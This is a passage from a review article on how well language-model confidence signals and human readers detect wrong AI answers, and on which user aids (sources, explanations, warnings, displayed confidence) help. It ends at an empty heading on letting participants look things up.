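For reasoning models, option probabilities lose much of their advantage. Stated confidence had the higher AUC in four of Kumaran's seven comparisons. On a set of very hard expert questions, its AUC was 0.62 for Gemini 3 Flash, against 0.55 for option probabilities. This is probably because the model has already settled on an answer by the time it writes the letter, so the letter's probability no longer reflects its earlier uncertainty. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers avoided this problem by stopping Gemini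 3 Flash's reasoning 90% of the way through and reading the probabilities there.

Newer models can do fairly well when they state their confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared their figures with agreement, meaning the share of ten answers that match the most common one. These are the AUCs for one group of tests:

| | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|
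| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.786 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.749 |

In two other groups of tests, the same models' stated confidence had AUCs of only 0.62 to 0.75. On mathematics problems in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), the AUCs were 0.64 for GPT-5 mini, 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A method that was trained on similar problems and also used a model's internal states reached 0.88.

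Combining two weak signals can work better than refining either one. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, averaging each model's stated confidence with the agreement between its answers.

| AUC | Stated confidence, one answer | Agreement, eight answers | Both combined, two answers |
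|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

The combination did better with two answers than agreement did with eight. It was weakest on law, where its AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for stated confidence. Law is also a subject where few lay users can check an answer themselves.

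Some of the highest AUCs come from medical questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) covers models built to output a probability for each option without writing any text. Their AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 on 1,273 questions. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave a probability of at least 90% to 979 answers, of which 2.7% were wrong. Solar Decide did so for 1,017 answers, of which 10.8% were wrong. Answers shown with the same confidence could therefore be wrong much more often in one product than in another.

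In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5's confidence had an AUC of 0.92, but the model made fewer than ten errors, so the figure is imprecise. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUC was undefined. Harder or much larger tests are needed to tell whether better models' confidence is informative.

### Classifiers trained on internal states

A language model represents each position in the text it processes as a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether an answer was correct. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model whose hidden states contain 2,304 numbers.

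The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the end of the answer and converts it to a probability. Alves and Vermeersch fitted the weights to about 75,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong. They also trained classifiers that used only the text of the source passage, question and answer. The table compares these classifiers with signals that needed no training. Its second column gives the share of answers that a system could accept without review if 95% of the accepted answers had to be right.

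| | AUC | Accepted at 95% accuracy | AUC on six unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using hidden states | 0.88 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.80 | 23% | 0.73 |
| Average probability of the answer's text | 0.80 | 15% | 0.73 |
| Same model asked to judge the answer | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0% | 0.60 |

More than 98% of the test questions came from SQuAD, a dataset that supplies a passage containing the answer with each question. A person could check many of these answers by reading the passage, but nobody measured how well people would do. The 0.88 result is good evidence that hidden states contain information that doesn't appear in the model's output, but it doesn't show that the classifier flags wrong answers better than people do.

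The other 164 questions came from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. On these, the classifier's AUC was only 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.70), so the 0.88 may not apply to questions about misconceptions. This doesn't prove that hidden states are uninformative about misconceptions, because the sample is small and the classifier was trained on few questions of this kind.

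### The cost of discarding doubtful answers

In published figures for factual questions reviewed by *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, most AUCs fall between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper's simulated model with an AUC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, that leaves 360 right and about 19 wrong, so users get no answer to more than 600 questions.

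At an AUC of 0.85, the model would still lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUC is at least 0.95. According to the paper, no published method has reached that level on questions that depend on knowledge.

The share of right answers a model must discard to meet a strict target depends mainly on how many errors get the very highest confidence, so the AUC alone doesn't determine it. If the confidence given to right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.71 would have to discard about 94% of its right answers to reach the same target. In Alves and Vermeersch's results, four signals had an AUC of 0.80, but at 95% accuracy they accepted from 9% to 23% of the answers. Someone choosing a signal for a product should look at the error rate among the answers it would accept, as well as the AUC.

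A warning has a smaller downside than a refusal, because the user still gets the answer and can decide whether to check it. But at an AUC of 0.71, many warnings will appear on correct answers, and users may learn to ignore the warnings.

### Where the signals fail

Semantic entropy is zero whenever a model gives the same answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors and acknowledge that it doesn't help with misconceptions learned from training text. In their tests, it still outperformed methods that could in principle catch both kinds of error, which suggests that arbitrary errors were common in those older models. If newer models answer more consistently, a larger share of their errors may be ones that semantic entropy can't detect.

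Automated signals may also track the difficulty of a question better than the correctness of an answer. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured models' certainty in the text they produced and compared it across pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For Qwen3-8B, the right answer had the higher certainty in 87% of pairs drawn from different questions, but in only 63% of pairs drawn from the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 69% and 53%. A user can use such a signal to decide which answers to check, but it is much less useful for choosing between two answers to the same question.

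A trained classifier can do worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. On the six datasets that Alves and Vermeersch had not used for training, the hidden-state classifier kept most of its AUC, but the share of answers it could accept at 95% accuracy fell from 62% to 21%. Part of the drop occurred because the language model got only 65% of these questions right, down from 81%. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on hidden states did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

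A long response may contain twenty true claims and two false ones, and a single score for the whole response doesn't show which to doubt. Averaging probabilities over more text can also obscure the relevant ones. In Alves and Vermeersch's tests, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.64 when the average covered a longer explanation and formatting as well as the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues checked long answers one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured how closely the new answers and the original claim agreed in meaning. This flagged false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was true, but checking a paragraph this way can take dozens of model calls. The newer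 *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation* similarly found that sampling methods did best on long answers about images, while stated confidence was close to chance.

Many commercial products don't reveal their probabilities, and hardly any reveal hidden states. Outsiders can still use stated confidence, repeated answers or a classifier that reads only the text. Alves and Vermeersch's text-only classifiers matched the AUC of the answer's average probability, so at least some of the signal can be recovered without access to probabilities.

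Finally, the AUCs depend on accurate marking. Most studies use a program or another model to decide which answers are correct, and *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found that researchers rarely check this marking against people's judgments. Cacioli did check, and found that the scoring program often marked correct answers as wrong, with a missed-match rate of 30%. Many of these answers were wordy or used a name that wasn't on the list of accepted answers. Such errors can make a good signal look bad, or a bad one look good if the marking program and the signal both penalise the same thing, such as length.

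### Can a second model check the first?

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so asking a second chatbot may not catch a wrong answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. This figure probably overstates the overlap, because a question that only one model got wrong counts as full agreement. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a large overlap. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same option much more often than the one time in three expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models and between models from the same developer.

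Manrique and colleagues also took a majority vote among the 15 models, which got 84.3% of the questions right. That was better than 11 of the models, but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 90.5%. They conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who knows which model is best, but it would help many users who don't.

Voting is also a different task from checking. A checker only has to disagree when the first answer is wrong, and it doesn't need the right answer to do so. The difference matters because models can make the same mistake, as a small study of genetics questions shows. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) put 100 questions to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in English and Turkish. Only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. Five questions drew more than one wrong answer,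 and the wrong answers to each of those questions were all the same. For example, every model that got the smallest human chromosome wrong chose 22, the answer in older textbooks, instead of 21.

The researchers warn that a second model may offer little protection on questions like these, but a calculation from their data is more encouraging. Half of the ten responses to the chromosome question were right, so a second response picked at random from the other nine would contradict a wrong first answer five times out of nine. Across all 23 errors, a second response would contradict the first 78% of the time, while contradicting only about 2% of the right answers. Treating disagreement as low confidence gives an AUC of 0.88.

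This is a rough estimate from very few errors, and some of the second responses would come from the same model in the other language. When two responses disagree, the first is wrong only half the time, so the user still has to find out which one to believe. A contradiction from a second model is still a good reason to look further. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly on hard questions and popular misconceptions, where two models may have learned the same error.

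A second model can catch more errors if it consults sources. The models in both studies had to answer from memory, so they couldn't correct an outdated fact that they had all learned.

### People and a signal on the same answers

Comparing AUCs for people and automated signals across studies is unfair because the questions differ, and because trained classifiers learn from thousands of marked answers while most human participants get no training or feedback. Steyvers and colleagues avoided the difference in questions by having people rate the same answers for which they had the model's confidence. The model's confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better than people's ratings did, but participants could use only the text and what they already knew.

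In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked online workers to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The workers could research the facts on the web. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common result, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

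Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. The majority verdict of the five or six workers who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then separated the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Verdicts that were right | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with low AI confidence | Other 1,638 |
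|---|---|---|---|
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |
| Majority of workers | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |

People were also less accurate on the low-confidence sentences, but only by 11 points, compared with 32 for the AI. Using the human verdicts on those 280 sentences (15% of the total) and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3% correct overall, about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results on these sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

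Some of the benefit remained even without several people voting. In a later round, individual workers without AI help averaged 69% on the low-confidence sentences, still well above the AI. When workers could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

This result depended on using the AI's low confidence to choose which 280 sentences to hand over to people. People did better than the AI on those sentences, but the AI was better on average, so giving people a random 15% of the sentences would have lowered the overall accuracy.

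A simple calculation shows when human judgement is worth adding to a signal. If a person's errors and the signal's errors are independent, and both follow the bell-curve model, the best combination of the two has

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

Adding a lay reader's judgments, with an AUC of 0.60, to a confidence signal with an AUC of 0.75 gives a combined AUC of only 0.76, while adding the judgments of someone with an AUC of 0.75 gives 0.83. The gain is smaller if the person and the signal give low ratings to the same answers, which is likely when both depend mainly on how hard the question looks.

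People therefore add the most when they have information the model doesn't. A pharmacist who knows that a common belief about a drug is false can catch an error that the model would repeat in all ten samples. A patient may know that an answer overlooks an allergy they never mentioned, and someone willing to open a reliable source can check a claim they know nothing about. A reader who has only the model's own explanation will usually do better by following a good confidence signal, if the product provides one.

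## What helps users find errors?

The aids that have worked best give people evidence to check or a reason to check it. Many others only make people more cautious, so they accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. A useful aid has to reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than it increases rejection of correct ones.

Comparing the percentage-point changes in false acceptance and false rejection isn't quite enough to judge a warning. Suppose a warning lowers false acceptance from 60% to 40% and raises false rejection from 10% to 20%. False acceptance falls by twice as much as false rejection rises, but d′, which measures how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, only rises from 1.03 to 1.09. Users have mostly just become stricter. Such a warning also becomes less useful as models get more accurate, because there are more right answers to reject and fewer wrong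 ones to catch.

### Explanations and evidence

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool whoever checked them. A search program found ten relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, read the passages and gave a verdict with a short explanation. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

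Each of five groups of 16 people worked with a different aid. The table converts their accuracy into how often they accepted or rejected ChatGPT's verdicts, and gives AUCs calculated with the bell-curve formula. Only the groups that read the ordinary explanation saw a verdict. For the others, "accepting" means independently reaching the same verdict as ChatGPT.

| What people saw with the claim | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right verdicts rejected | AUC |
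|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51% | 39% | 0.57 |
| Wikipedia passages | 46% | 21% | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 65% | 13% | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 44% | 27% | 0.71 |
| Passages and explanation | 57% | 13% | 0.75 |

People who read passages judged 73% of the claims correctly, and people who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 74% correctly, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. Those who read explanations were also faster, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation judged only 35% of the claims correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

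The passages were less misleading, but people who read them were still right only 54% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong. One reason is that ChatGPT had worked from the same passages, and the search that found them sometimes missed evidence that both ChatGPT and the people checking it needed. ChatGPT's verdict was right 80% of the time when the passages contained all the evidence needed, and 68% of the time when they didn't.

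Si and colleagues conclude that giving people both the passages and the explanation has no benefit over the passages alone, but their groups of 16 were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. People given both rejected fewer correct verdicts than people given only the passages (13% against 21%) but accepted more wrong ones (57% against 46%). At ChatGPT's 78% accuracy, people given both would judge about 77% of its verdicts correctly, the highest rate of any group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

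When people had only ChatGPT's explanation and still caught a wrong verdict, 41% of the reasons they gave were that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, it rejected the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated both as facts. When people also had the passages, 64% of their reasons referred to something in the passages, and they could catch errors even in explanations that were consistent.

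Source links also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

### Arguments for both sides

To keep a one-sided explanation from misleading people, the model can also argue for the opposite answer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this mostly made people more cautious. False acceptance fell by 21 points and false rejection rose by 14, while the AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.71. Per 100 claims, people accepted about five fewer wrong verdicts but rejected about 11 more right ones.

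Part of the problem was that ChatGPT could write a convincing argument for a false claim. One such claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly ranked Torre fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader without the passages had no way to tell which argument matched the source.

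Recchia and colleagues tested the same idea in conversations with a chatbot. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, without using the web. The researchers told them the assistant was right most of the time and suggested ways to test it, such as asking about specific facts or restarting the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer. Half the participants also read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for each option.

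The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly. Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting GPT-3.5's direct answer every time.

On average, questioning GPT-3.5 made participants more confident in its answers even when they were wrong, though their confidence rose more when the answers were right. The researchers measured this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Participants moved towards GPT-3.5's answer by an average of 1.51 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who started at 50%, those shifts lead to 82% and 69%.

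In 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong, the participant ended up with the right answer. Combined with participants' overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that they accepted about 82% of GPT-3.5's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, for an AUC of roughly 0.66. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree with it. Without those cases, the AUC is about 0.61, similar to that of lay readers who could not ask questions. In another 40 of the 72, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both.

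Reading arguments for both sides made people more cautious. They moved towards GPT-3.5's answer by an average of 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the other group. They were also right more often when GPT-3.5 was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. This result would pass the test, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. In the planned analyses, the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73% against 69%) or increase the difference between how far people moved towards right and wrong answers.

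The arguments also made people's probabilities less accurate. The average Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between each stated probability and the truth, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them, where lower is better. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model's 75% accuracy. When most answers are right, people who trust every answer get good scores, and extra doubt makes scores worse overall.

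### Twenty minutes of research

These participants had little time and no outside sources. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom more time and access to outside sources. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 per question. The questions covered the same topics as before, except that the Lojban questions were now about translation instead of grammar. Participants gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 that explained its reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, but participants again knew only that the answers were right most of the time.

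Half of the participants also got six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer, written as research questions. One Lojban question depended on whether a word meant "cry" or "scream", and GPT-4 usefully suggested looking up the exact translation of each word. But experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

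The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them got 73% of the questions right, and those without them got 74%. Both groups' final estimates moved equally far towards GPT-4's wrong answers, but those of the group with suggestions moved less far towards its right ones. The suggestions therefore seem to have made participants more doubtful only of the right answers. They did the most harm among the first 67 participants. Among the other 39, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, the groups performed about equally well.

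Participants spent a total of roughly 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. But the web contained useful information. Ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers got 73% right, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. Under the bell-curve model, someone who correctly weighed their online findings against GPT-4's answers could have reached about 80%, if those findings were independent of GPT-4's mistakes.

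What seems to have gone wrong is that research increased people's confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. The paper shows this in a chart, but its other figures allow an estimate of the total rise from the first estimate to the last. Let w be the average shift towards GPT-4's answer, in log-odds, when that answer was wrong. In the group without suggestions, the shift was 0.72 larger when the answer was right, and the average shift towards the correct option was 1.17 over all the questions. Since three quarters of GPT-4's answers were right,

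0.75(w + 0.72) − 0.25w = 1.17,

which gives w ≈ 1.26. The same calculation for the group with suggestions gives 1.25. A shift of that size takes a person from 50% to 78% confidence in a wrong answer. Some of it came from reading GPT-4's answer, and the chart shows a further rise after the research.

Judging by the freelancers' notes, this may have happened because many of them treated a failure to find anything against GPT-4's answer as support for it. One became more confident in a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer". That inference is reasonable if searches usually turn up evidence against wrong answers, but these searches often didn't. Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs.

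Misleading evidence could also have contributed. GPT-4 may have got those 12 questions wrong because the easiest text to find on the subject supports the wrong answer, which would mislead an open-minded searcher too. People's own research was still useful on average, since about two thirds of the total movement towards correct options came after they had read GPT-4's answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker among experts or with better methods of checking.

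### Warnings, highlighting and hints

Most chatbot users won't spend 20 minutes on an answer, so developers have looked for aids that work within the response. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such aids in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, chosen at random to be good or bad, and answered again. They could earn a bonus for correct answers both before and after the advice.

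One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer about relying on it. A third saw it with the words GPT-4o was least certain about highlighted, and a fourth saw reasoning that did not give the answer.

The aids reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved how appropriately people relied on GPT-4o, and only on the logic questions. The experiment included just two of those questions, so the effect might not carry over to others. Withholding the answer made people better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but they took considerably longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after wrongly following or wrongly ignoring the advice than after making the right choice.

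In the jar task, rejecting wrong advice isn't always the best choice, because the advice can still improve a participant's estimate. One jar held 856 jellybeans. If a participant guesses 300 and GPT-4o suggests 600, moving towards 600 makes the estimate more accurate. Bo and colleagues therefore judged the advice by whether it was better than the participant's first guess.

Of the three, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked it less than plain advice. It is also easy to misread, because a model's uncertainty about a word may only mean that several words would work equally well, such as "big" and "large", while a false date can have a high probability. Highlighting based on whether each phrase is factually supported avoids this problem. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Do and colleagues in which such highlighting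 made answers easier to check and increased people's trust. But greater trust doesn't show that people got better at finding errors, since people who trust answers more may also accept more incorrect ones.

Another suggestion is that users should answer the question themselves before they see the model's answer. They then form a view without the model's influence, and a disagreement can alert them to a possible error. Neither Bo and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues can show whether this works, because all their participants answered first. Bo and colleagues argue that experiments without this step exaggerate how much people rely on AI, since participants have less reason to engage with the question. But answering first isn't enough, because participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments did so and still moved towards wrong answers. It should help most when users know something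 about the subject, since otherwise they are comparing the model's answer with a guess.

There is little evidence on whether training helps users find errors. All the physicians in the Pakistan trial had AI training, so the trial can't show what difference it made, but flawed suggestions still lowered their accuracy. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a short video explaining how language models work made people more sensitive to contradictions in both right and wrong answers.

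Another problem with optional aids is that many people don't use them. Liao and Sundar's verification button lowered trust in false health advice only among those who pressed it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, money and feedback made people accept much less of the wrong advice without making them reject more of the right advice, but those participants could have solved many of the puzzles alone.

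### Displayed confidence

Automated confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones better than most readers do, so showing them to users seems like an easy way to help. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested how people respond to such displays. They showed each of 5,151 American adults, all regular users of AI, a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol to take. Half of the answers were wrong, including one that gave the starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

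Some participants saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer itself. Others saw icons for sources or no indicator. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, so the confidence indicator and the answer's correctness had similarly small effects on ratings. The indicator changed ratings of correct and incorrect answers by similar amounts. Answers with source icons were not rated significantly more accurate than answers with no indicator.

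The signs were random, so the experiment didn't test whether accurate signs would help, but their effect can be estimated. Given how widely the ratings varied, the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55. If every right answer had carried a high-confidence sign and every wrong answer a low-confidence one, a user who followed the signs alone would have had an AUC of 1. The effects of correctness and the signs, added together, would have given the users in the experiment an AUC of only about 0.59.

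People may have made so little use of the signs because they didn't know what the signs meant. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight young AI users about similar displays. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A user who believed this would check less carefully, even if the percentage was perfectly calibrated.

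The participants also had no chance to learn whether the signs were reliable, and their ratings had no consequences. People learned to use an AI's stated confidence well when Li and Steyvers gave them 50 rounds of practice with immediate feedback. Displayed confidence may therefore help regular users of a reliable system much more than this experiment suggests. But Fregosi and colleagues found that it can backfire when it is low or miscalibrated.

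If a chatbot understates its confidence by the same amount in every answer, users will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and their ability to tell the two apart will not change. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers should prefer cautious confidence signs, partly because people lost more trust in a chatbot when an answer shown with high confidence turned out to be wrong. Such caution may still be sensible for drug doses.

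### Doubting an answer without having a better one

An aid can make people better at detecting errors and still leave their final answers no better, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. Suppose a question has k options, and a reliable signal puts the probability that the model's answer is right at q. A user with no knowledge of the subject has to divide the remaining probability equally among the other options, so each has a probability of (1 − q)/(k − 1). Switching to one of them helps only if

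(1 − q)/(k − 1) > q, which simplifies to q < 1/k.

When a question has two options, the user should switch if the model's answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If it is 40% likely to be right, switching raises the chance of a correct answer to 60%. With four options, a user who has no other information should switch only if the model's answer is less than 25% likely to be right. At 40%, each alternative has a 20% chance, so the user should keep the model's answer even though it is probably wrong. When a question has no fixed options, such a user will almost never gain by switching.

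Users who detect an error may still not know the right answer. This is one reason why, in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to the model's confidence helped people detect errors but did not improve their own answers. It also limits how far other results apply. Si and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, so correctly rejecting one answer revealed the other. The same improvement in detection would produce a smaller gain in correct answers on most questions that people ask a chatbot.

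Doubting an answer is more useful when the user can ignore it or check it, as well as choose another option. If a signal marks 100 answers as 40% likely to be right, a user who keeps them all has 40 right answers. A user who ignores them all avoids 60 errors but loses 40 right answers, which is worthwhile if believing a wrong answer does more than two thirds as much harm as a right one does good. A user who can answer 80 of the questions from a reliable source, and keeps the model's answers to the other 20, has 88 right answers.

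That last figure depends on users finding a source that settles the question and understanding it correctly. The freelancers could search the whole web and had 20 minutes per question, but many lacked the legal or medical knowledge to recognise information that would contradict GPT-4's answer. A link to the relevant passage can save users much of the search, provided a non-expert can follow the passage.

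## How should an experiment on error detection be built?

Many of the differences between these experiments' results come from how researchers designed them. Choosing different errors, offering a bonus or adding a line to the instructions can change the share of errors people catch without changing their ability to detect them. Recent models make these experiments harder to design because their answers contain so few mistakes.

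### Natural or planted errors

An experimenter who plants errors also decides how easy they are to find. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) had language models look for 346 planted errors in financial figures. Depending on the model, they caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, which were often obviously implausible, but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. For example, a 12.8% change to Boeing's cost of goods sold gave a believable number.

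The type of error matters even more. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted flaws in chains of reasoning and had a model check them repeatedly. The model identified contradictions in 100% of checks, made-up facts in 95.6% and omissions in 28.4%. People also found omissions the hardest to spot. An experimenter could therefore get almost any detection rate by changing the mix of error types.

Natural errors avoid this problem if they come from the model under study. Errors from an older model may be too easy to detect, as the exam solutions by GPT-4 and o1 suggest. Researchers should also save the answers in advance, because a model may change its answer in a live conversation, as GPT-3.5 did with some participants in Recchia and colleagues' study.

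### The share of wrong answers

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%.

Most of this effect is response bias. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one. Their criterion for reporting a target shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, although this may be an overestimate because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not detectably change.

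If the same is true of chatbot answers, an experiment with many wrong answers can measure AUC reasonably well but will overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary use. Reading an answer differs from searching an image, though, and attention may matter too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials. If rare errors make readers' minds wander, their ability to detect errors could fall as well.

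Participants' knowledge of the error rate can matter as much as the rate itself. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells in images. The students knew what share of the images showed a cancerous cell but received no feedback during the main task. When that share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells.

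Without feedback, the effect can disappear or reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people began to count more items as members of a category when it became rare. Chatbot users get little immediate feedback, so it is hard to predict which way they would shift. Researchers should tell all participants the true error rate, or deliberately vary what they tell them. Participants who are told nothing will rely on their experience of chatbots, which may not fit the questions in the experiment.

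A warning may have less effect than the experimenter expects. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable.

### How to sample the questions

Selecting questions evenly across levels of model confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did, can change the model's AUC. For example, including more answers with middling confidence makes right and wrong answers harder to separate.

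A better way to measure the discrimination gap is to run the model on thousands of questions, mark the answers, and draw one random sample from the right answers and another from the wrong ones. AUC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The experiment can therefore include far more errors than the model normally makes and still estimate the model's usual AUC. It should also estimate people's usual AUC, provided that the higher error rate doesn't change how they judge the answers.

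Choosing questions because people find them hard can push participants' AUC below 0.5, as happened with bare answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Such questions are useful for studying misconceptions but can't show how well people judge ordinary answers.

### Recording the participant's own answer

If a participant gives the same wrong answer as the model, the model may have misled them, or they may already have believed that answer. Recording the participant's answer before showing them the model's separates these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on when people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them did this.

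It also allows two more specific measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the AI gives it. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who starts out right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong. The second measure requires many AI errors. Someone who knows 35% of the answers and sees 40 from a model that is 95% accurate will, on average, see fewer than one wrong AI answer to a question they got right.

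Chatbot users rarely write down their own answer before asking, so having participants do this is unrealistic and may make them think harder. A good compromise is to have a random half of the participants answer first. Comparing the two halves then also shows how much difference answering first makes.

### Allowing people to look things up

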